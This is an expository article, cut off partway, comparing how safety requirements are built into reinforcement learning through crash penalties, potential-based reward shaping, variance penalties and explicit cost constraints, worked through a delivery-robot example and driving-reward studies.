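# Safety requirements in reinforcement learning: reward penalties, risk-sensitive objectives, logical goals and explicit constraints compared

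## How an agent is given its task, and what it means to require safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance and the fine-tuning of language models among the uses of reinforcement learning.

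That aim does not include safety. A designer who wants a robot that is quick and also seldom hits anyone has to build the second requirement into the number that the agent maximises, or add it as a separate limit on what the agent may do. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to do this. Its methods differ a good deal in what anyone can prove about the policies they produce.

### The Markov decision process

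The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. A policy π, which may be random, gives each action a probability π(a | s) in each state. Following a policy produces a run, which is a sequence of a state, an action, a reward, the next state, and so on until the task ends.

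"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that still affects the future. For example, if worn brakes make a robot slower to stop, the state must include brake wear.

The return of a run is the total reward that the agent collects in it, usually with a discount:

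G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The aim of plain reward maximisation is to find the policy π with the highest expected return E[G], averaged over everything that might happen under π. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the risk-neutral criterion because it depends only on the average return, not on how widely returns vary around it.

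Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, describe γ as a measure of how short-sighted the agent is. They also interpret discounting as random stopping, since the discounted sum ranks policies just as a plain sum would if every run had a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step. The choice of γ matters for safety because it determines how much future accidents count. With γ = 0.9, an accident fifty steps away counts for about half a per cent as much as the same accident now.

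The reward r(s, a) is also Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current step. "Ten points for reaching the customer" fits this form, but "ten points for reaching the customer, provided the robot ran no red light on the way" fits only if the state records whether the robot ran one.

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all that people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. A goal that includes a limit, such as "be quick, but keep crashes below a given rate", is an obvious case to test against those conditions.

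### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can do one of three things on each trip: take the short route, take the long route, or wait at the depot. A delivery earns 10 points by the short route and 6 by the slower long route. Either route can end in a crash, and a crashed trip earns nothing. The owner requires an average of at most 5 crashes per 1,000 trips.

| Choice | Reward without a crash | Crash probability | Expected reward per trip | Expected crashes per 1,000 trips |
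|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Long route | 6 | 0.001 | 5.994 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As an MDP this is about as small as they come. There is one state in which the robot chooses, and a run lasts one step, so the return is simply the reward of the trip and discounting plays no part. If x is the share of trips on the short route and y the share on the long one, with waiting for the rest, then

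expected reward per trip = 9.9x + 5.994y

expected crashes per trip = 0.01x + 0.001y

The short route earns an expected 9.9 points a trip, against 5.994 for the alternative, so plain reward maximisation sends the robot down the short route every time. The robot then crashes 10 times per 1,000 trips, twice what the owner allows.

The agent forfeits 10 points each time it crashes. But at one crash in a hundred trips, the average loss is only a tenth of a point per trip, and the short route leads by almost four points. The agent has found the best policy for the problem it was given, but that problem did not include the owner's requirement.

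### Inside the objective or beside it

A designer can encode safety implicitly, using only the objective, without stating how much harm is acceptable. The designer can instead encode it explicitly by setting a limit separate from the objective. Any given policy then either meets that limit or fails it.

The requirement "at most 5 crashes per 1,000 trips" is explicit. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives an example of an implicit one, a recycling robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. These rewards don't specify how often the battery may die. That depends on how many cans there are and how fast the battery drains, and the designer learns it only by solving the MDP or watching the trained robot.

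An explicit limit usually applies to a cost, a second signal c(s, a) that is separate from the reward and counts unsafe events or measures harm. Some of the costs in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, are counts, such as 1 for every step above a speed limit or outside the permitted region. Others grow with the severity of the violation, for instance with how deep the agent goes into a hazardous area. The limit on the cost is adjustable, so the same task can be easy or hard. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP.

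García and Fernández's division of the field predates this pair of terms and differs from it slightly. They first separate methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores, for instance by starting from a teacher's demonstrations. Most methods in the first group use one of three criteria.

The worst-case criterion picks the policy whose worst possible return is highest. García and Fernández borrow an example from Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can fall to 44 + 2γ, while another always yields 310 + 2γ. The criterion picks the second policy because its worst return is 266 higher, even though its expected return is 1 lower. Critics usually object that the criterion gives full weight to disasters so rare that they may never occur.

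The risk-sensitive criterion has a parameter β that sets how strongly risk counts. In one common form, the agent maximises E[G] − βω, where ω measures risk, for example as the variance of the return or the probability that the run ends in an error state such as a crash. Another form averages an exponential of the return. All of these are implicit, as is the worst-case criterion. Even when ω is the probability of ending in an error state, the objective only trades that probability against return and sets no limit on it.

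The constrained criterion, the explicit one, maximises E[G] over only those policies that satisfy stated limits. García and Fernández were unsure how to classify it, and their doubt concerned the same distinction between implicit and explicit. They point out that the quantity being maximised stays the same, so the criterion might belong with the methods that leave the objective alone, but they decided that adding constraints changes the problem enough to group it with the methods that transform the objective.

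The same quantity can often be either an implicit or an explicit requirement. Variance is implicit when it is subtracted from the mean and explicit when it is capped. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the same option for goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about whole runs. Some researchers convert the formula into a reward, and others impose it as a constraint.

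Changing the reward to account for safety lets a designer use any ordinary learning algorithm without modification. But Paternain and colleagues object that the weight a designer puts on safety has no straightforward relation to the probability that the agent stays safe, and that too large a weight can yield a policy that is safe only because it never does the task. A designer who uses constraints must also pick a number, the threshold. García and Fernández list this choice first among the drawbacks of the constrained criterion, since a bad threshold is either too permissive or too restrictive. Unlike a penalty weight, though, a threshold is in units that an owner, an insurer or a regulator can argue about.

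### What to limit

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022 and found no general definition of risk. Depending on the author, risk can mean randomness in the environment, error states, or costs and constraints.

The choice is narrower with explicit limits. Wachi and colleagues collect seven common formulations, and the most important differences are between limiting average harm, limiting the probability of harm and forbidding harm outright.

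A limit on expected cost has the form

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is the constraint level. It is among the most popular formulations, largely because the left-hand side has the same structure as the expected return, so the existing mathematics and software carry over. Its weakness is that it is an average. Picture two warehouse robots. One scrapes a shelf exactly once on every run. The other is spotless on 99 runs out of 100 and scrapes shelves 100 times on the remaining one. Both average one scrape per run, and with no discounting a limit of one treats them alike. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, press this point: under such a limit, violations on every single run are acceptable so long as the total stays low enough. They consider that unsuitable for something like driving, where one collision is already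 too many.

A limit on the probability of harm has the form

P(the run ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ δ

and a policy that meets it is (1 − δ)-safe. The first warehouse robot now scores 1 and the second 0.01. The severity or number of the scrapes no longer matters, only whether there were any.

The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding the expected number to 0.05 also holds the probability to 0.05. Both Paternain and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use this to replace a probability limit, which is awkward to optimise, with an expected-cost limit that standard algorithms can handle. The implication does not run the other way. The second warehouse robot, with its 1 per cent chance of any scrape, meets a 5 per cent limit, yet its expected number of scrapes is twenty times 0.05. The expected-cost limit therefore excludes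 some policies that the probability limit allows, and Chen and colleagues prove that the best reward under it is equal or lower. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the two as separate problems. A suitable cost can imply the probability limit, but the two are not equivalent.

Wachi and colleagues write the strictest safety limits as conditions that must hold with probability 1 at every step, c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ, where ξ might be a speed limit, or zero if the cost counts any harm. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adopts a limit of this type because an optimal policy can satisfy a limit on average cost while individual runs still break the rule. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit on expected cost to zero, which has the same effect. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if harm has probability zero. Wachi and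 colleagues add that stricter formulations usually yield less reward, as one would expect, since they leave fewer policies to choose from.

For the delivery robot, the expected cost per trip equals the probability of a crash, because the robot can crash only once per trip. At five crashes per 1,000 trips, both are 0.005. If crashes were banned outright, the robot would stay at the depot. The rate is only an average, so a robot whose true crash rate is exactly 0.005 will crash more than five times in nearly four out of ten batches of 1,000 trips.

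### What "guaranteed" can mean

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as requiring safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" leaves open when the agent must be safe. A claim that a method is guaranteed safe may be about the best policy, the policy that training produces, or everything the agent does during training.

A guarantee about the optimum means that every policy that is best under the stated objective meets the safety requirement. Plain reward maximisation does not give this guarantee, as the delivery robot shows. An explicit constraint does, provided that at least one policy can meet the limit, because the best policy is chosen only from those that meet it. For an implicit objective, we must show that the guarantee holds separately for each task and set of weights.

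A guarantee about the optimal policy concerns a policy that training may never find. Krasowski and colleagues warn that even with a correctly defined reward, the trained policy may be unsafe, for instance because the agent meets situations in use that it never met in training. A guarantee about the learner, which is a proof that the training algorithm arrives at a policy that meets the requirement, partly addresses this problem. Many algorithms described as "constrained" lack such a proof. Wachi and colleagues' survey lists 18 algorithms that learn by acting in the environment under a limit on expected cumulative cost. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, including constrained policy optimisation, one of the best known. Five have a guarantee that holds after convergence, and one has a guarantee that also covers training. Mestres and colleagues judge that the convergence proofs for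 the common methods rest on restrictive assumptions.

Krasowski and colleagues class both reward penalties and constrained optimisation as "soft constraints", because in both the agent is free to try anything at first and learns about danger from experience. An explicit limit defines what counts as safe, but it does not by itself stop the agent from exceeding that limit.

The most demanding guarantee is safety during training. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require every policy πₙ that the agent carries out, from the first episode on, to have an expected cost at or below the limit d. They note that the problem is ill-posed without prior knowledge, since nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the environment. Their method assumes a rough model of the environment with a known bound on its error, and at least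 one policy that is safe under every version of the environment the model allows. Because the guarantee covers only expected cost, individual runs can still exceed d.

Mestres and colleagues obtain a looser guarantee that requires less of the learning algorithm. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the violation throughout training stays below a margin that depends on the bias in the algorithm's estimates and on how many runs it samples per update. They tested the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that the practical version does not satisfy all of the theory's assumptions. *SB-TRPO* does not address safety during training and assumes that training takes place in simulation, where accidents cause no harm.

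Suppose the delivery robot starts without the table of crash probabilities. It can learn how dangerous the short route is only by driving it, and 100 trips are not enough to be sure, because with a true crash rate of 0.01 there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them ends in a crash. Taking the long route from the first day would satisfy the owner throughout, but this requires prior knowledge that the long route is the safe one.

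## Penalties and reward shaping: putting a price on unsafe events

The simplest way to put safety into the objective is to subtract points for every unsafe event. The agent then maximises the expected return under a new reward,

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − k·c(s, a)

where c is the cost and k is the penalty coefficient, a number the designer picks before training and leaves alone. Averages add up, so this amounts to maximising the expected total reward minus k times the expected total cost.

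The coefficient sets how much reward it takes to offset one unsafe event. With k = 500, a crash subtracts as many points as the delivery robot earns from 50 short-route deliveries. The best policy will include an extra crash whenever it brings more than 500 extra points before the penalty, and will avoid it otherwise.

### The delivery robot at different prices

If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the three choices have these expected values per trip:

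short route: 9.9 − 0.01k

long route: 5.994 − 0.001k

wait: 0

Taking the short route instead of the long one gains 3.906 points and adds 0.009 crashes, or 434 points per extra crash. The short route is therefore best when the penalty for a crash is below 434 points, and the long route is best when it is between 434 and 5,994. Once the penalty reaches 5,994, neither route is worth taking.

| Penalty coefficient k | Best choice | Expected crashes per 1,000 trips |
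|---|---|---|
| Below 434 | Short route | 10 |
| Between 434 and 5,994 | Long route | 1 |
| Above 5,994 | Wait | 0 |

The owner's figure of 5 crashes per 1,000 trips does not appear in the table. A robot can hit it exactly by taking the short route on four trips in nine and the long route on the rest, which earns an average of 7.73 points a trip before penalties. But no value of k makes that mixture the only best policy. The mixture is optimal only at k = 434, where both routes, and every mixture of them, average 5.56 points a trip after penalties. At that penalty, the robot does just as well by always taking the short route, which causes 10 crashes per 1,000 trips.

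A penalty can still keep the robot within the limit. Any k between 434 and 5,994 leads to four fewer crashes per 1,000 than the limit allows, but the owner gives up about 1.7 points a trip for this extra safety.

The designer also has to know where 434 is, and it moves. Suppose k is 500 and a short-route delivery becomes worth 12 points instead of 10. The switching price rises to 654, and the robot goes back to the short route and its ten crashes per 1,000. Or suppose somebody repairs the short route and its crash probability falls from 0.01 to 0.006. The switching price is now 789, so the robot returns to the short route and crashes 6 times per 1,000 trips, which is over the limit. Making the road safer has made the robot break the rule. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the same sensitivity in larger tasks: without careful tuning, penalty methods give either overly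 cautious policies or persistent violations. (Methods that adjust the weight during training until a stated limit holds are a form of explicit constraint.)

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A penalty is supposed to change which policy is best. Designers also add reward terms to speed up learning, which is slow when an agent receives reward only at the end of a long task. This is called reward shaping, and an example is giving the agent extra points for getting closer to its destination. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the main theorem in this area, describes a well-known way shaping can go wrong. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

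Klassen's toy version has the same flaw. Each step loses the agent 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step to the right earns a bonus of 3. A step right followed by a step back therefore earns a net 1 point, so an agent that repeats this forever collects more points than one that reaches the goal.

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

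F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Stepping towards the goal earns points and stepping back loses them. To see what this does to a whole run, add up the discounted shaping rewards over T steps:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the run never ends, the last potential's term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the run ends, the designer has to set the potential of every end state to zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spells out. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The same holds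 from any later state, so the best actions there don't change either.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, so it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns no shaping reward. But over the whole run, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is the same constant for every policy, so looping gains nothing.

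Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the transitions or the rewards, a shaping term that depends on single transitions is certain to preserve the best policy only if it has the potential form. Other terms may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a crash penalty of k = 100 does not have the potential form but leaves the delivery robot on the short route, although the designer needs to know the crash probabilities to find this out.

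Shaping that meets the theorem's conditions cannot make the optimal policy safer, because it leaves that policy unchanged. Suppose the designer tries to discourage crashes by giving the state "crashed" a potential of −500. A crash ends the trip, so the theorem requires a potential of zero there, which removes the deterrent. If the designer keeps the −500 anyway, then with γ = 1 the shaping term subtracts exactly 500 points for every crash. This is the same as the penalty k = 500, so it changes the task, and the robot moves to the long route. If the robot can instead get up after a crash and carry on, it loses 500 points on entering the crashed state but regains them, up to discounting, when it leaves.

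Harmless shaping can still affect how long the agent takes to learn. In one of the original experiments, as Klassen describes it, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner, and each move goes astray one time in five. The potential is a rough estimate of the number of steps left. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind substantially reduce learning time. An agent that learns sooner may well have fewer accidents while learning, but the theorem does not cover accidents.

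### The prices in driving research

In practice, designers rarely separate shaping from penalties. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. They did this mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten gave its reward, discount factor, time step and end conditions in full.

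Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, two more arguably did, and four did not. The shaping terms rewarded the car for behaviour such as keeping to the middle of the lane or overtaking, or penalised it for changing lanes. These are rules of thumb for good driving, and each is sometimes wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight of the thirteen were among the ten papers studied closely. None of the eight explained which part of the reward was the real objective and which was guidance, or discussed whether the guidance left the best policy unchanged. One team, working with a racing game, did notice that its cars missed the best line around the track partly because the reward held them to the centre.

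Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth task a collision seemed to be impossible), and seven of the nine gave the higher score to the trip that ended in a crash.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress, and by Knox and colleagues' account it subtracts only 0.00002 points for total collision damage, the equivalent of a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. They estimate that on a one-kilometre route a car scores 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. The main deterrent to crashing under such a reward is losing the points from the rest of the trip, just as the unpenalised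 delivery robot loses only its 10 points. Another reward subtracted points for every moment the car was below its target speed. Under that reward, a car that stayed parked until time ran out scored about −3,711, while one that crashed halfway scored about +175.

Two rewards did put the parked car above the crash. To find out how much risk they tolerate, Knox and colleagues used an idea from utility theory, the indifference point. They looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying put:

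G(parked) = p·G(arrives) + (1 − p)·G(crashes)

which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crashes)] / [G(arrives) − G(crashes)]

At this point the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, and the crashed trip adds half a route. The distance per crash is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

One of the two rewards was for crossing a junction. It gave 0.8 for arriving, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for crashing, so trying to cross has the same expected reward as staying parked when the probability of arriving is p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. That is roughly five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 km per crash on a route of about 20 metres. The other reward, for driving through crowds, gave 1.02 km per crash.

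For comparison, Knox and colleagues took police-reported collision rates for American drivers of different ages and estimated the rate for a drunk 16–17-year-old by multiplying the sober rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable.

These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers, and they left out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. The racing game also should not be held to the standards of a public road. Still, only very large errors would close a gap of 2,000.

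The test measures how much risk is acceptable under the objective if the only alternative is to stay parked, so a lax indifference point doesn't show how the trained car will drive. For the delivery robot with k = 500, comparing a short-route trip with waiting gives 10p − 500(1 − p) = 0, or p = 0.98. Under this objective, a trip scores higher than waiting at the depot until the crash rate reaches nearly 20 per 1,000 trips. Yet the best policy at k = 500 crashes once per 1,000 trips, because a safer route is available.

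The usual defence of small penalties is that large ones teach the agent not to move. Early in training the agent drives badly, so under a heavy collision penalty standing still is the better choice, and the agent settles on it and never improves. Suppose the delivery robot, before training, crashes on one long-route trip in ten. Its expected value is then 5.4 − 0.1k, so it does better by waiting at any penalty k above 54, although a trained robot would keep driving the long route at penalties up to 5,994.

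Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a lenient reward. In their view, the right penalty is part of the task definition and should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. A weight chosen to suit a beginner becomes too small as the agent improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value during training. They left it to future work to show that this succeeds in practice, so it remains unclear how hard it is to learn from such a reward.

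Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms and weights by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. A weight found this way depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training as much as on anyone's view of how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues propose money as a common unit instead. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Where harm has a price, as a dented bumper does, a penalty in money is a sensible objective. But the penalty doesn't determine how often the harm happens, and the official measures that Knox and colleagues list for self-driving cars, such as miles per collision, are rates.

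### How large a penalty is large enough

A ban on crashes is easier to express as a penalty than a rate of 5 per 1,000, because any k above 5,994 keeps the delivery robot at the depot. In longer tasks, the agent may also reach states from which it can no longer avoid an accident, such as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. The penalty then has to outweigh any reward the agent can earn between reaching such a state and the accident.

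Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a short proof of how large it must be. They assume that the environment is deterministic, that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that once an accident has become unavoidable it happens within H steps. After the accident the agent receives −C at every step for ever. An unsafe action therefore earns at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on, which is worth at most

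[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe for ever, and that is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any C above 0.11 is large enough. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the figure is 193, because discounting gives the accident almost no weight when the agent makes the decision that causes it.

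Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result, for a single penalty p on failure. If there is an upper limit T on the time between the point of no return and the failure, then a finite threshold p* exists. Above it, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, and is also the best of all the policies that do so. This is a guarantee about the optimum, obtained with a penalty alone. For tasks in discrete steps, their threshold is

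p* = [R_lost·(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low] / γᵀ

R_lost is the highest reward available in a state from which failure is certain. R_out is the highest reward for any step that ends outside the safe region, and R_in is the lowest reward for any step that stays inside it. V_low is what the best safe policy earns from the worst safe starting point. A designer needs all of these values, along with T, to compute p*, and Massiani and colleagues concede that they are often hard to obtain.

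The formula is useful even without exact inputs. Because it divides by γᵀ, the penalty grows exponentially with the delay before failure, so it helps to penalise the earliest event that makes failure certain. For a robot driving along a shelf, that event is going over the edge, which happens before it hits the floor.

Under the formula, shaping can also raise the penalty needed for safety. Massiani and colleagues computed policies for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they gave a reward only for resting at the target position, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave 1 point for being near the target at any speed, a typical shaping term, the penalty had to reach 111. This was because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect points as it passed the target.

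All this applies when failure is banned. For the case where some risk is allowed, Massiani and colleagues construct a two-action example in which the only penalty that makes the permitted risk optimal also makes every other level of risk optimal, as with the delivery robot at k = 434.

A ban must also be achievable. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under a worst-case limit, replaces the reward with −n whenever the model breaks the limit, and lets n grow to infinity. In the resulting problem, an optimal policy with a finite value breaks the limit with probability zero. This holds if some policy meets the limit and has a finite expected return. If no policy can meet the limit, every policy's value falls without bound as n grows, and the penalty gives no reason to choose one over another.

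Massiani and colleagues' theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics. In a random environment there may be no policy that is sure to avoid failure, so Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. They replace the reward in unsafe end states with a value below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/C}

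D is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy that is sure to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices matter, and is unrelated to the penalty in Thomas and colleagues' proof. For each pair of policies, there is a state where their chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

For the delivery robot, D is 1, rewards run from 0 to 10, and C is 0.001, the difference in crash probability between waiting and the long route. The formula gives −10,000, a larger penalty than the 5,994 the robot needs, because the formula must work for any rewards in that range. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' theorem also states that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. Taken literally, that is wrong for this robot, which waits at k = 6,000. "Safe" here means having the lowest achievable crash probability, so the robot stays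 at the depot and makes no deliveries.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that C and D are hard to estimate from experience, since both involve every policy the agent might follow. Their practical algorithm instead sets the penalty using the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far, and updates it as those estimates change. This avoids hand-tuning but loses the formula's certainty while the estimates are still wrong. Simply choosing an enormous penalty also has a drawback. In a small grid world, the agent took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty for stepping into lava was larger.

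The choice of learning algorithm can also undo the guarantee. Many current algorithms, including soft actor-critic, add a bonus for keeping the policy random, with a weight α called the temperature. The best policy then gives every action some probability, however bad the action. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that no finite penalty then reproduces the ban exactly, although a large enough one comes as close as the designer likes. With k = 10,000 and α = 1, for example, the delivery robot would still take the long route on about 1.8 per cent of trips. Above a finite threshold, however, the most probable action in each state is the same as it would be under the ban. A designer can therefore train with the bonus and then deploy a policy that always takes the most probable action.

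The original theorem may not hold for neural networks. Its proof treats the values of safe and unsafe states as independent, so a huge penalty on unsafe states doesn't change the values of safe ones. A network stores both in the same parameters, and *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether any finite penalty is then sufficient. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, safety depended on a separate check rather than on the penalty. The check used a model of the system to stop unsafe actions before the agent could carry them out. The agent lost reward each time the check intervened, and this penalty improved training.

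## Variance penalties: discouraging unpredictable returns

To set a crash penalty, the designer has to say which events are unsafe and put a price on each. A variance penalty needs neither. It treats a policy as risky if its returns vary widely, whatever the cause, and subtracts a multiple of that variation from the average. The agent maximises

E[G] − λ·Var[G]

where

Var[G] = E[(G − E[G])²] = E[G²] − E[G]²

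and λ, which the designer chooses, sets how much average return the agent will give up for a steadier one. The idea comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 to judge portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, give a typical engineering motive: a factory process with good average quality can still ruin equipment if it occasionally becomes unstable.

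A variance penalty keeps the reward of every step the same and changes only how the possible returns are combined into one number, whereas a crash penalty changes the rewards of individual steps and still averages the returns. Variance measures how widely returns differ across all the runs a policy can produce, so a single run has no variance.

### Whole returns and single steps

Researchers have penalised either the variance of the whole return, Var[G], or the variance of single-step rewards, which measures how much rewards differ from step to step. *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (1989), an early example, penalises variability in the stream of rewards.

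Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, show that the variance of the return and the single-step variance can differ widely. If the policy, the environment and the rewards are all deterministic, every run has the same return, so the variance of the return is zero. The single-step variance is still positive unless every step gives the same reward. In their maze, each step on the safe path loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns a fixed bonus. Raising the bonus from 10 to 20 leaves the variance of the return at zero but raises the single-step variance from 10 to 36.4. An agent that penalises single-step variance therefore has a reason to avoid the goal, although reaching it involves no risk.

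The single-step version gives some control over the variance of the return. Luo and colleagues cite a proof that Var[G] is at most the single-step variance divided by (1 − γ)², but with γ = 0.99 this bound is 10,000 times the single-step variance. The delivery robot's runs last one step, so its two variances are the same.

### The delivery robot without a crash penalty

A route that pays w points, or nothing after a crash of probability p, has variance w²p(1 − p). This is 0.99 for the short route and about 0.036 for the long one. The three choices therefore score

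short route: 9.9 − 0.99λ

long route: 5.994 − 0.036λ

wait: 0

The short route is best until λ reaches about 4.1, the long route is best from there to about 167, and waiting is best above that. A λ of 10, for example, would keep the robot within the owner's limit of 5 crashes per 1,000 trips, but as with the penalty coefficient, the designer can find this out only by doing the calculation.

Mixing the routes does worse than it did under a crash penalty. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, give the variance of a policy that follows one policy with probability q and another otherwise:

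q·σ₁² + (1 − q)·σ₂² + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

The last term is extra variance from not knowing which policy the agent will follow. The mixture of routes that gives exactly 5 crashes per 1,000 trips has a variance of 4.23, more than four times that of the short route alone. The mixture could tie for best under a crash penalty, but under a variance penalty it is not best for any positive λ.

The right λ also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100. At λ = 1, the robot takes the short route if a delivery there earns 10 points, but it switches to the long route if the designer multiplies every reward by 10.

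### A better route that the agent rejects

Suppose the robot discovers a third route that never crashes. It pays 10 points or 30 with equal chance, so its mean is 20 and its variance is 100. Its worst result equals the best result on the short route, and no owner would hesitate. The agent prefers it to the short route only if

20 − 100λ > 9.9 − 0.99λ

which means λ below about 0.102.

| λ | Best choice | Expected crashes per 1,000 trips |
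|---|---|---|
| Below 0.102 | Third route | 0 |
| Between 0.102 and 4.1 | Short route | 10 |
| Between 4.1 and 167 | Long route | 1 |
| Above 167 | Wait | 0 |

Making the agent slightly more averse to risk takes it from no crashes to ten per 1,000.

There are two reasons for this. First, variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones, so an unexpected 30 adds as much to it as an unexpected 10. Second, a crash affects the variance only through the reward it loses. If the robot could knock someone over on the short route and still collect its 10 points, the return would always be 10, the variance would be zero, and the agent would prefer the short route at every λ.

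A crash penalty can fix the second fault. Setting k = 100 isn't enough on its own to move the robot off the short route, but a crash then turns a return of 10 into −100, which raises that route's variance to about 120. A λ of 0.03 is then enough to make the long route better than the short one. The first fault remains, because the robot still prefers the long route, with its one crash per 1,000, to the third route once λ exceeds about 0.16.

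### What a low variance guarantees

Low variance does limit how often a return can fall far below its average. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that for any t > 0

P(G ≤ μ − t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²)

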